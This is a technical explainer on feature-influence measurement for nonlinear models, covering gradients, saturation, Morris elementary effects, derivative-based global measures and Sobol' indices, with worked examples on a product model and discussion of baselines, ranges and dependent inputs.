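# Measuring Feature Influence in Nonlinear Models: Sensitivity Analysis, Averaging and Shapley Methods, and the Baselines and Data They Need

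## Feature influence and the extra inputs its measurement may need

Feature influence is the effect that an input feature of a trained model has on the model's output. For example, a credit model may take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default, and a measure of feature influence quantifies the effect of income on that probability. The methods come from different fields. Engineers used sensitivity analysis to find which uncertain inputs to a simulation made its result uncertain. Statisticians plotted predictions against one variable while averaging over the rest. Machine-learning researchers took a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players and adapted it to divide a prediction among features. Most of these methods require something besides the model: a comparison input, a range for each feature, a probability distribution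 or a dataset. Different choices of these can give different influence values for the same prediction.

The model is a fixed function f that takes a list of feature values x = (x1, …, xd) and returns one number, f(x). A feature is one entry in the list, such as a patient's age. If a classifier returns a score for each of several classes, the analyst picks one class and uses its score as f(x).

A linear model has the form f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βdxd, and any other f is nonlinear. A nonlinear model can curve in a single feature, as x1² does, and it can contain an interaction, a part that depends on several features jointly and can't be written as a sum of one-feature functions. Logistic regression is nonlinear, as neural networks are. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model's predicted risk is a curved function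 of a linear formula, so the same coefficient means a different change in risk for different patients.

### One prediction or many, output or accuracy

A local question concerns a single prediction, such as how an applicant's income affected their score. A global question concerns the behaviour of f over a whole population of inputs. The global answer can differ from the local ones. If a feature raises the output for half the population and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its average effect is zero, and Scholbeck and colleagues warn against reading such an average as a lack of influence.

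A feature's influence on a model's output differs from its influence on the model's accuracy. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) defines one global measure by how much the output varies with a set of features and another by how much those features improve the model's performance. The second measure requires the true outcomes as well as the inputs. One can also ask whether a feature made a particular prediction more or less correct.

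*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which a feature influences a model's output but is not needed for accurate prediction. Suppose the data contain the same measurement twice, so that x1 = x2 in every record, and the outcome equals that measurement. The model f(x) = ½x1 + ½x2 predicts it perfectly. Raising x1 alone by 2 raises the output by 1, so x1 influences the output. But a new model that uses only x2 is just as accurate, so x1 scores zero on the paper's risk-based measure, which is the lowest error achievable without the feature minus the lowest error achievable with it. That measure concerns the best model in a class, not f itself. If one keeps f and shuffles x1 across the records, f starts making errors. Whether x1 matters for accuracy therefore depends on whether anyone retrains the model.

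The methods above analyze f directly, while the alternative is to fit a simpler model to f and interpret that model instead. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model to f's outputs at altered copies of one input, while a distilled tree is a decision tree trained to reproduce f's outputs over many inputs. The coefficients or splits describe the simpler model, and they apply to f only to the extent that the model fits f well. LIME's fit also depends strongly on the kernel width, a setting that determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original input.

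### Why "the effect of x1" has no single value

The product model f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 is one of the simplest functions with an interaction. At the input (1, 1), its output is 1. How much of that output is due to x1?

One could take the derivative with respect to x1, which equals x2, so it is 1 at (1, 1), 3 at (1, 3) and −2 at (1, −2). One could also change x1 and measure the change in output. With x2 = 1, moving x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 and moving it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5. With x2 = 3, both figures triple. In general, a step of size h in x1 changes the output by h · x2. The product is linear in x1 when x2 is fixed, so the starting value of x1 matters only by setting the length of the step. In a curved function, steps of the same length can have different effects depending on where they start. For x1², a unit step from 0 adds 1 and a unit step from 1 adds 3, while the derivative at 1 is 2.

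Sharing out the output is harder still. Let both features move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so that the output goes from 0 to 1. If x1 moves first, nothing happens until x2 follows, and x2 seems to have done everything. In the opposite order the credit goes to x1. Fumagalli and colleagues give formulas that make the role of the comparison point explicit. With a baseline b = (b1, b2), meaning one chosen input for comparison, the product model splits exactly into

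x1x2 = b1b2 + b2(x1 − b1) + b1(x2 − b2) + (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2).

For f = x1x2, the output at (1, 1) is the sum of four terms: the output at the baseline, the separate effect of x1, the separate effect of x2, and their interaction. With a baseline of (0, 0), the interaction accounts for the whole output. With (0.5, 0.5), each term equals 0.25. With (1, 0), the separate effect of x2 accounts for the whole output and the interaction is zero. The function contains an interaction whatever the baseline, because x1x2 cannot be written as a sum of one-feature functions, but how much of f(1, 1) counts as interaction depends on the baseline.

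In a linear model, a feature's slope β is the same whatever the values of the features, so "one more unit of x1 adds β1" is true without further conditions. But the feature's contribution to a given prediction, calculated as slope times value, depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. If each degree of temperature adds 0.5 to the output, a temperature of 20 °C contributes 10. When the same model is written in kelvin, that temperature contributes about 146.6, and the constant term β0 is smaller to make up the difference. The slope and all predictions stay the same. The contribution is therefore unambiguous only when stated relative to a chosen value b, as β(x − b).

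Software often chooses the baseline without telling the user. Gradient times input, a common score for neural networks, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that in a linear model this product is the feature's exact contribution only relative to an input of all zeros, and that if the analyst has normalised the data, zero corresponds to the mean. Neither baseline is necessarily a realistic input. In their test case, a three-variable chaotic model called the Lorenz-63 system, the all-zero state lies outside the set of states that the system visits.

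Slopes and contributions also disagree in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63 and compared several scores over 500 states. The correlation between plain derivatives and scores with a built-in zero point, such as gradient times input, was between −0.08 and 0.02. It was this low partly because multiplying by a normalised input, which is negative about as often as positive, flips many signs. When the signs were removed, the correlation rose to at most 0.35, which is still low for quantities that users often treat as interchangeable.

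### Dependence at three scales

Before asking how much a feature influences f, one can ask whether f depends on it at all. Raskutti and colleagues define non-dependence at three scales. Here, x₋j denotes all features except feature j.

- Anywhere in the domain: f does not depend on feature j if some function g of the other features satisfies f(x) = g(x₋j) for every x.
- In a neighbourhood: f does not depend on feature j near x if such a g reproduces f on some open region around x.
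- At a point: f does not depend on feature j at x if the derivative ∂f/∂xj is zero there.

(When they turn to gradient maps, the three authors also call the zero-derivative condition "local", so the formulas are a safer guide than the names.)

If a feature has no effect anywhere in the domain of a smooth f, it has no effect near any given point, and so its derivative there is zero. Neither implication holds in reverse. A zero derivative at a point does not rule out an effect nearby. The product model has zero derivative in x1 at (1, 0), but x1 has an effect at inputs arbitrarily close to that point, such as (1, 0.01). Similarly, a feature with no effect near one point may have an effect elsewhere. A decision tree that splits on x1 only at the value 5 is flat in x1 around x1 = 1 but still depends on x1. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that for trees and random forests the derivative is zero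 at most data points, so in these models a zero derivative is very weak evidence that a feature has no influence.

The three definitions refer only to f and its domain, not to a data distribution, and the domain contains every combination of feature values, however unlikely. In the duplicated-measurement example, f depends on x1 because f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. But (2, 0) never occurs, since x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. It is an off-distribution input, a combination that the training data rule out or make very unlikely. On the inputs that do occur, ½x1 + ½x2 equals x2. An auditor who wants to know what the computation uses will count the dependence as real, but someone interested only in predictions for actual cases may not care about it.

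Two evaluations of f can prove that it depends on feature j, if the inputs differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. But no finite number of evaluations can prove that f is independent of feature j unless we know something about the structure of f.

Measuring the size of a feature's influence often requires more than f alone. Raskutti and colleagues measure dependence on feature j over the whole domain as the largest difference between two outputs whose inputs differ only in that feature. For x1 in the product model, this is 1 if both features range from 0 to 1, 100 if both range from 0 to 10, and infinite if both are unbounded. The analyst therefore has to specify the ranges.

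### What the analyst has to supply

Many methods measure influence by removing features, but the function f needs a value for every feature, so its output "when only x1 is known" is undefined. Each method therefore needs a convention for defining that output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods and distinguishes 14 such conventions among them. Each convention assigns an output to every coalition, meaning every subset of features treated as present. Nearly all the conventions agree with f when every feature is present, but they can differ for any other coalition.

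In the product model, the result depends heavily on what replaces an absent feature. At (1, 1), with only x1 known, the output equals the value that replaces x2. Setting x2 to zero gives 0, while drawing it uniformly between 0 and 10 gives 5 on average. If x2 always equals x1 in the data and both have mean 0, drawing x2 from the data without regard to x1 (the marginal expectation) gives 0 on average, but drawing it from the records in which x1 = 1 (the conditional expectation) gives 1.

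The methods fall into three families. Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records the response, either at one point or over a whole distribution. In the second case, Sobol' indices measure the share of the output's variance associated with each feature. Averaging methods trace the output against one feature while averaging over the others. Partial dependence averages predictions, while accumulated local effects (ALE) add up average slopes. Game-theoretic methods divide one prediction among the features, mostly with the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds to each coalition of the others. Integrated Gradients uses a continuous version of the same idea, accumulating derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the explained input.

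| Family | Method | From the model | Feature ranges | Baseline | Distribution | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Derivative at a point | Gradient | – | – | – | – |
| Sensitivity | Single-feature change | Outputs | – (but a step size) | – | – | – |
| Sensitivity | Sobol' indices | Outputs | Only if the distribution is uniform | – | All features | Optional |
| Averaging | Partial dependence | Outputs | For the plotted feature | – | The other features | Optional, as a sample |
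| Averaging | ALE | Gradients or output differences | For the plotted feature | – | The other features, given the plotted one | Usual, as a sample |
| Division | Baseline Shapley | Outputs | – | Yes | – | – |
| Division | Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a line | – | Yes | – | – |
| Division | Shapley, uniform draws | Outputs | Yes | – | Follows from the ranges | – |
| Division | Shapley, marginal expectation | Outputs | – | – | Absent features | Optional, as a sample |
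| Division | Shapley, conditional expectation | Outputs | – | – | Absent features, given the present ones | Usual, for estimation |
| Division | Shapley, tree paths | Tree structure | – | – | Approximated by the tree | Counts of records per branch |
| Division | Shapley, retrained models | A model for each coalition | – | – | – | Yes, with outcomes |

Needing a distribution is different from needing the training data, although in practice people tend to treat them as the same requirement. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that an analyst can estimate marginal attributions from the training set or any other sample. An auditor without access to the training records can therefore still use them, though a different sample will in general give different attributions. Methods that retrain the model do need the training data. The tree-path variant falls in between.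 Users don't have to supply any data, but the result still depends on the dataset because the method weights each tree's branches by how often the dataset follows them.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. This seems right for methods that divide a prediction into shares, since a share is always relative to some reference. The derivative is an exception for a single feature in fixed units, and its row of the table contains only the gradient. But ranking features by their derivatives depends on the units used. Recording body weight in grams instead of kilograms divides its derivative by 1,000 without changing the model's predictions. To compare weight with age, the analyst must decide how many kilograms count as much as one year. This decision is usually based on data, for example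 by treating one standard deviation of each feature as equivalent.

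## Sensitivity at a point: derivatives and single-feature changes

The derivative of f with respect to one feature requires neither a baseline nor data, so it is a natural first measure of influence at a single input. The gradient is the list of all d derivatives at that input. For a neural network, software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass using backpropagation, which is also used in training to adjust the weights. An analyst who can only query the model can estimate each derivative by changing one feature by a tiny amount and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes d + 1 evaluations.

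Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining single predictions with the gradient. For a two-class classifier, they used the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the entry is the rate of that increase.

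Baehrens and colleagues ran their largest test on mutagenicity, a chemical's capacity to cause mutations in DNA. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures were toxic and five were detoxifying. When all 142 were ranked by mean gradient, nine of the ten toxic ones came near the top, and the five detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138. The ranking hides differences between compounds. Epoxides, which are among the toxic substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroids that contained them but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids. Chemists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. These results are good evidence that the model had learned some real chemistry and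 that gradients can reveal it. It is less clear what a single gradient entry means here, because a derivative describes an arbitrarily small change and the counts can change only by whole numbers.

The gradient is useless for a classifier that returns only a class label, because the label is constant almost everywhere. For such classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth substitute to the labels at the training points and differentiate it. The resulting explanation describes the substitute rather than the classifier, and computing it requires data.

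Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied derivatives to image classifiers. Near a given image, the score for a class is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and its coefficients are the derivatives. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels and displayed the results as a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change alters the score most. They tested whether these pixels lie on the object by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition, although the network's training data included no locations. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. So the brightest pixels tend to lie on or near the object, but the test doesn't measure how much of the score they account for.

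Plain gradients are still used, partly because they take little compute, but Sarpong and Commey note that these gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Other current methods, such as Integrated Gradients, use gradients as part of a larger calculation.

### Three local measures in the product model

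*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes gradient times input as the analogue of multiplying a linear model's coefficients by the feature values, which practitioners do to debug a prediction. A single-feature change is the change in output when one feature moves by a chosen step h and the rest stay fixed. The table gives each measure for the product model f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, with the value for x1 first.

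| Measure for feature j | Needed besides f and x | Units | At (1, 1) | At (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, ∂f/∂xj | Nothing | Output per unit of feature j | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input, xj · ∂f/∂xj | A meaningful zero for feature j | Output | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Single-feature change, f(x with xj + h) − f(x) | The step h | Output | h, h | 0, 0 |

At (1, 1), gradient times input assigns 1 to each feature, which makes 2 in total, although the output is only 1. The excess has a simple cause. Doubling both features multiplies the product by 2², and for any function that scales with the power k in this way, gradient times input sums to k times the output (Euler's theorem). A product of three features would give three times the output. Sarpong and Commey write that the scores add up correctly only when f is linear, which is slightly too strict. A network of ReLU units without constant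 terms scales with the power 1, so its scores add up to the output even though it is nonlinear. (A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

Single-feature changes double-count in the same way. Setting either x1 or x2 alone to 0 lowers the output by 1, but setting both to 0 also lowers it by only 1. When features are redundant, single-feature changes undercount influence instead. For f = max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither appears to have any influence, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

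At (0, 0), all three measures miss the influence of the features in the product model. The derivatives are zero, and changing one feature by any amount leaves the output at zero because the other feature is still zero. But changing both features to 1 raises the output to 1. Baehrens and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that varied one input of a neural network over an interval while fixing the others. They argue that changing inputs one at a time can't measure their interactions.

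They also suggest that, where the gradient is zero, one can examine the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and take the direction in which the function curves most. For the product model, the second derivatives with respect to x1 alone and x2 alone are zero, and the mixed one is 1. The direction of greatest upward curvature is therefore (1, 1), an equal increase in both features. If each feature increases by t, the output grows as t². Decreasing both by t raises the output just as much, so the Hessian shows that the features matter together but not whether either has a positive or negative influence.

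Single-feature changes are more practical than derivatives for models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees, and for features that take only whole numbers. The analyst can also change a group of features at once. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper on image classifiers, covers parts of an image and records how the classifier's output changes. The size of the change to the input depends on what covers the pixels, so the method already requires a replacement value, which is effectively a baseline.

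### Saturation

A function that rises and then levels off has a derivative of zero on the flat part. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with one feature and f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though x is the only feature and so must account for the rise from 0 to 1. Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value doesn't help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out, since 2 times 0 is 0. Second derivatives don't help either, because they are also zero where the function is flat.

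A single-feature change can get past the flat part if the step is long enough. Lowering x from 2 to 1.5 changes nothing, lowering it to 0.5 costs 0.5 and lowering it to 0 costs the full 1. SmoothGrad has a similar dependence on scale. Sarpong and Commey show that its average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f. In this example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a slope of about 0.02 at x = 2, and a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.16. The noise level therefore acts as a choice of how far around the input to look. (Many implementations average absolute gradients instead, and the result is then not the gradient of any blurred model.)

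The zero derivative at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of a slightly larger or smaller x. Similarly, a small raise does not change the score of a loan applicant whose income is already far above the level at which the score stops rising. The zero is misleading only when someone reads it as the feature's share in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it an error because they require a nonzero score for any feature that is the only difference between an input and a baseline with different outputs. That requirement assumes a baseline, which the derivative does not use. Integrated Gradients meets the requirement and gives x the full score of 1 when the baseline is 0. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the score then depends on the baseline.

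Saturation also occurs in widely used models such as logistic regression, where the derivative of the predicted probability p with respect to a feature with coefficient β is β · p(1 − p). This is 0.25β at p = 0.5 but about 0.001β at p = 0.999, so every feature looks about 250 times less influential when the model is this confident. The ranking of the features doesn't change, because p(1 − p) multiplies every coefficient. An analyst can avoid the shrinkage by differentiating the log-odds instead of the probability.

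*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tests attribution methods on recurrent networks with known inner workings and adjustable saturation. Three of its networks classify every input identically and differ only in a scaling factor, by less than 0.001, but their gradient-based heatmaps are qualitatively different. When gradients are near zero, even their ranking of features may therefore be unreliable, since the remaining differences can come from details that don't affect any classification. In the same tests, Integrated Gradients was much more resistant to saturation than gradient times input.

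### Elementary effects: many single-feature changes

All the measures so far depend on the point at which the analyst takes them. Morris addressed this in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), a paper on finding which inputs have important effects in computer simulations with many inputs. His method repeats single-feature changes from many starting points. The steps below follow *Procedure*, a page in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for approximating simulations.

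1. The analyst chooses a range for every feature and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.
2. They divide each range into p equally spaced levels and fix a step Δ. Morris suggested Δ = p/(2(p − 1)) with an even p. With p = 4, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the step is 2/3.
3. From a random point on this grid, they change one feature by Δ, then another from the new point, until every feature has changed once. This path has d + 1 points.
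4. Each change gives an elementary effect, the difference in output divided by Δ.
5. They repeat this for R random starting points. For each feature they then calculate the mean of its R elementary effects (μ), the mean of their absolute values (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ).

Morris's method requires R(d + 1) model evaluations for R starting points and d features, or 210 for 10 starting points and 20 features. Morris used only 3 or 4 starting points in his examples, while the mogp-emulator documentation cites values between 10 and 50 from later work.

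If f is linear, a feature's elementary effects are all equal and σ is zero. A positive σ means that the feature's effect varies with the starting point. In the product model, the elementary effect of x1 is x2. If both features range from 0 to 1 and x2 takes each of its four levels equally often, μ and μ* are both 0.5 and σ is about 0.37. If both features instead range from −1 to 1, the negative effects cancel the positive ones, so μ is 0, while μ* is about 0.67 and σ is about 0.75 (per original unit of x1). An analyst who looked only at μ would wrongly discard both of the model's features. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) credit Campolongo and colleagues with introducing μ* to avoid this cancellation.

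σ doesn't distinguish an interaction from a curved effect of a single feature. For f = x1² on the same grid from 0 to 1, the elementary effects are 2/3 and 4/3, so σ is 1/3 even though f has no interactions. Kucherenko and Iooss add that the method can't separate interactions between two features from interactions among many, and that it misses effects on a scale much smaller than Δ. In an extreme case, f = sin²(3πx1) oscillates between 0 and 1 but equals 0 at all four grid levels, so all three statistics are zero. A finer grid or random starting points off the grid would expose the oscillation, but the analyst would have to suspect it first.

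### Derivative-based global measures

As Δ shrinks to zero, an elementary effect turns into an ordinary derivative. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures (DGSM) therefore average derivatives at points drawn from the whole range of inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss consider the mean squared derivative the most useful of them:

νj = E[(∂f/∂xj)²].

Squaring prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, and since the points need not lie on a grid, regular oscillations can't be missed because they fall between grid levels. If software can differentiate the model backwards, as it does for neural networks, computing all d derivatives at a point takes at most four to six times as much computation as evaluating f once, however large d is.

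Much of the interest in νj, the mean squared slope in feature j, comes from its link to the total Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that involves feature j, alone or in interactions. For independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1, the total index is at most νj/(π²V), where V is the variance of the output. This bound follows from the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary around its average over an interval if its mean squared slope is small. When νj is small, the variance due to feature j must therefore be small as well.

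In the product model with both ranges from 0 to 1, νj is 1/3 and V is 7/144, so the bound is 0.69, while the total index of each feature is 4/7, or 0.57. Kucherenko and Iooss also give a bound that weights each squared derivative by ½xj(1 − xj), so that slopes near the ends of the range count for less. For the product model, this bound equals 4/7 exactly. They state that equality requires a function that is constant in the feature, but a function that is linear in the feature also attains it. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures and their link with Sobol sensitivity indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) also gives lower bounds.

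Because νj gives only an upper bound, a small value shows that feature j contributes little to the variance, but a large value doesn't show that it contributes much. A function can be steep while its values stay within a narrow range. For example, f = x1 + 0.1 · sin(20πx2) adds a small, fast ripple to a straight line. Here ν1 is 1 and ν2 is about 20, yet x2 accounts for less than 6% of the variance. The bound for x2 is about 23, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that νj and the share of variance can rank features very differently in highly nonlinear models. The derivative measure is therefore suited to screening, where an analyst with a hundred features wants to find those that are safe to fix at some value.

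The constant 1/π² applies to the uniform distribution on an interval of length 1, and other distributions have other constants. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the bound from uniform and normal features to a much broader class of continuous distributions. Some heavy-tailed distributions satisfy no such inequality. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) therefore studies versions that weight the squared derivative according to the feature's value, which can also tighten a loose bound. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025) derives a formula for such weighted measures. Once f is written as a sum of basis functions chosen to suit each feature's distribution, νj is a weighted sum of the squared coefficients and can be computed without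 further sampling of derivatives.

### Where the ranges enter

The derivative is the only measure in this section that requires just the model and the input being explained. Gradient times input also depends on where each feature's zero point is. A single-feature change requires a step, which people often base on the feature's range or standard deviation. Elementary effects require a range for every feature, which determines both the grid and the step. Derivative-based global measures require a distribution, but if the analyst assumes that the features are uniform and independent, a range for each feature is enough. The ranges usually come from data.

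The features' ranges can decide their ranking. In *morris {sensitivity}*, the manual page for a widely available R implementation of Morris's method, Pujol and Weber strongly recommend rescaling the features when their orders of magnitude differ. For f = x1 + x2, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 10, both slopes are 1, but the elementary effects after rescaling are 1 and 10. That result is sensible if x2 really does vary ten times as much as x1, but if the upper limit of 10 came from one faulty record, the ranking reflects that record.

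Separate ranges also don't show which values occur together. In the earlier example of a measurement recorded twice, most points in a grid built from the two ranges never occur. With four levels per feature, x1 differs from x2 at 12 of the 16 points.

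## Variance-based sensitivity over a distribution of inputs

Variance-based sensitivity analysis treats the input as random and measures how much of the output's variance comes from each feature. The analyst supplies a probability distribution over inputs instead of a grid. Engineers developed the approach for simulators, and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) still presents it as a representative global method, to use alongside explanations of single predictions. The same calculation works for a trained model, which usually runs much faster than a simulator.

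### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The method is based on the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which decomposes f into a sum of a constant, functions of single features, and interaction terms. For two independent features, the construction has three steps.

1. The constant f0 is the average output, E[f(x)].
2. The one-feature function f1(x1) = E[f(x) | x1] − f0 gives the change in the average output once x1 is known. The function f2(x2) does the same for x2.
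3. The interaction f12(x1, x2) is what remains after subtracting f0, f1 and f2 from f.

With more features the subtraction continues through groups of three, four and so on, which gives 2^d terms for d features.

Each term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features, so the terms are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. For example, if x1 stays fixed while x2 varies, f1 is constant and f12 averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms.

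For the product model with both features uniform between 0 and 1, the terms are

x1x2 = ¼ + ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x2 − ½) + (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½).

A uniform feature on this range has variance 1/12, so each one-feature function has variance 1/48, or 3/144, and the interaction has variance 1/12 · 1/12 = 1/144. The three variances sum to 7/144.

At (1, 1) all four terms equal 0.25, as they did with the baseline (0.5, 0.5). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that averaging over the distribution gives the same terms as setting the absent features to their means whenever the features are independent and f is linear in each feature with the others fixed. The terms differ for a curved function such as x1², which averages 1/3 between 0 and 1 but equals 1/4 at the mean, x1 = 0.5.

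### First-order and total Sobol' indices

The Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', turn these variances into shares. For feature j, the first-order index is

Sj = Var(E[f(x) | xj]) / Var(f(x)),

which is the share due to the one-feature function fj alone. The total index adds every interaction in which feature j takes part:

Tj = E[Var(f(x) | x₋j)] / Var(f(x)).

The numerator of feature j's total index is the variance that remains, on average, when every feature except j is known. In the product model, each first-order index is 3/7, the interaction's share of the variance is 1/7, and each total index is 4/7. The first-order indices add up to 6/7 because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 8/7 because both include it.

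First-order and total indices suit different decisions. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes several such uses. An engineer who can measure only one uncertain input precisely should pick the one with the highest first-order index, since that index is the expected fractional drop in output variance from learning the input's value. To simplify the problem by fixing some inputs, the engineer should choose inputs with total indices near zero. A first-order index of zero is not enough, because the input may still affect the output through interactions.

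### Estimating the indices from paired inputs

Computing the indices from their definitions would take an average inside an average, but using pairs of inputs removes the need for the inner one. If two random inputs differ only in x1, half the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over such pairs, equals the numerator of T1. This is again a single-feature change, with a random starting point and a random step. If the two inputs instead share only x1, the covariance of their outputs equals the numerator of S1, because only x1 can make the outputs rise and fall together.

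A common design produces both kinds of pair from the same runs. The analyst draws two independent tables, A and B, of N random inputs each, and for every feature j makes a copy of A with column j taken from B. Each row of this copy differs from the matching row of A only in feature j, and shares only feature j with the matching row of B.

For example, let a row of A be (0.2, 0.5) and the matching row of B be (0.8, 0.9). The mixed row for x1 is (0.8, 0.5). The product model's outputs for the A, B and mixed rows are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.40. Half the squared difference between 0.10 and 0.40 is 0.045, and the average of this quantity over many rows approaches 4/144, or about 0.028. The outputs 0.72 and 0.40 are used in the covariance for the first-order index.

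The design has two original tables and d mixed ones, so it requires N(d + 2) model runs. With 20 features and N = 1,000, that is 22,000 runs, compared with 210 for the elementary-effects design in the previous section. Other ways of combining the outputs also work, and *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (Owen, 2012) compares their efficiency.

A neural network can do 22,000 runs quickly, but a simulator that takes an hour per run is too slow for this. Engineers instead train a fast approximation of the simulator, called an emulator, and analyse that. Saves and colleagues warn that equally accurate emulators can depend on the inputs in completely different ways, so an emulator that predicts well may still have different sensitivity indices from the simulator.

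### How the assumed range changes the ranking

In the product model, the one-feature function of x1 is x1's deviation from its mean, multiplied by the mean of x2, so its variance is the variance of x1 times the square of x2's mean. The interaction's variance is the product of the variances of x1 and x2. The table shows the results for several pairs of ranges, with x1 and x2 independent and uniformly distributed.

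| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Variance of f | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 7/144 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 55/144 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 31/144 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1/9 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1/9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The function is the same in every row. When both inputs range from −1 to 1, positive and negative effects cancel, as they did in the mean elementary effect μ, so both first-order indices are 0, while both total indices are 1.

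In the third row, moving x2's range from 0–1 to 1–2 doesn't change how much x2 varies, but its share of the variance falls from 43% to 10%. This happens because x2 sets the slope of f in x1. When x2 is always at least 1, changes in x1 have larger effects, so x1 accounts for most of the variance. One feature's ranking can therefore depend on what the analyst assumes about another.

For a linear model with independent features, the variance due to feature j is βj² times that feature's variance (Owen and Prieur, 2016, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*). Changing units doesn't affect this product, because multiplying a feature by 1,000 divides its coefficient by 1,000. Unlike derivatives, Sobol' indices are therefore the same whether a feature is measured in grams or kilograms. But widening a feature's assumed range does change the result, and the width enters squared.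 For f = x1 + x2 with ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 10, the rescaled elementary effects were 1 and 10, while the variance shares are 1/101 and 100/101. An incorrect upper limit therefore distorts the variance shares even more than the elementary effects.

For a simulator, the distribution usually represents engineers' uncertainty about an input, such as the strength of a material. For a trained model, it usually describes a population, so the indices depend on that population as well as on the model. For example, age will account for a smaller share of the variance in a credit model's output among students than among all adults if students' ages vary less and the model treats the two groups alike.

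### What breaks when the inputs are dependent

The calculations so far assume independent features. Owen and Prieur say that independence is extremely rare in observational data. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods handle poorly.

Owen and Prieur illustrate the difficulty with f = x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Because x1 helps predict x2 and vice versa, the one-feature functions are (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2. Subtracting both from f leaves −ρ(x1 + x2), which appears as an "interaction" although f is a sum of the two features.

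At ρ = 0.5 the three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the variance of f is only 3. The terms are now correlated, and their covariances contribute the difference of −2.25, no part of which belongs to either feature in particular.

The Sobol' indices can still be computed, but the total index can now be smaller than the first-order index. In this example, each first-order index is 0.75 and each total index is 0.25. Learning x1 removes much of the variance because it also helps to predict x2, but once x2 is known, learning x1 removes little more.

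Mixing columns from the two tables despite the dependence would give shares that add up, but they would divide the variance of a different population, one in which the features are independent. For example, if f = x1 − x2 and both features record the same measurement, the output is 0 for every real record and has no variance. Independent draws would still make the output vary, with half the variance due to each feature.

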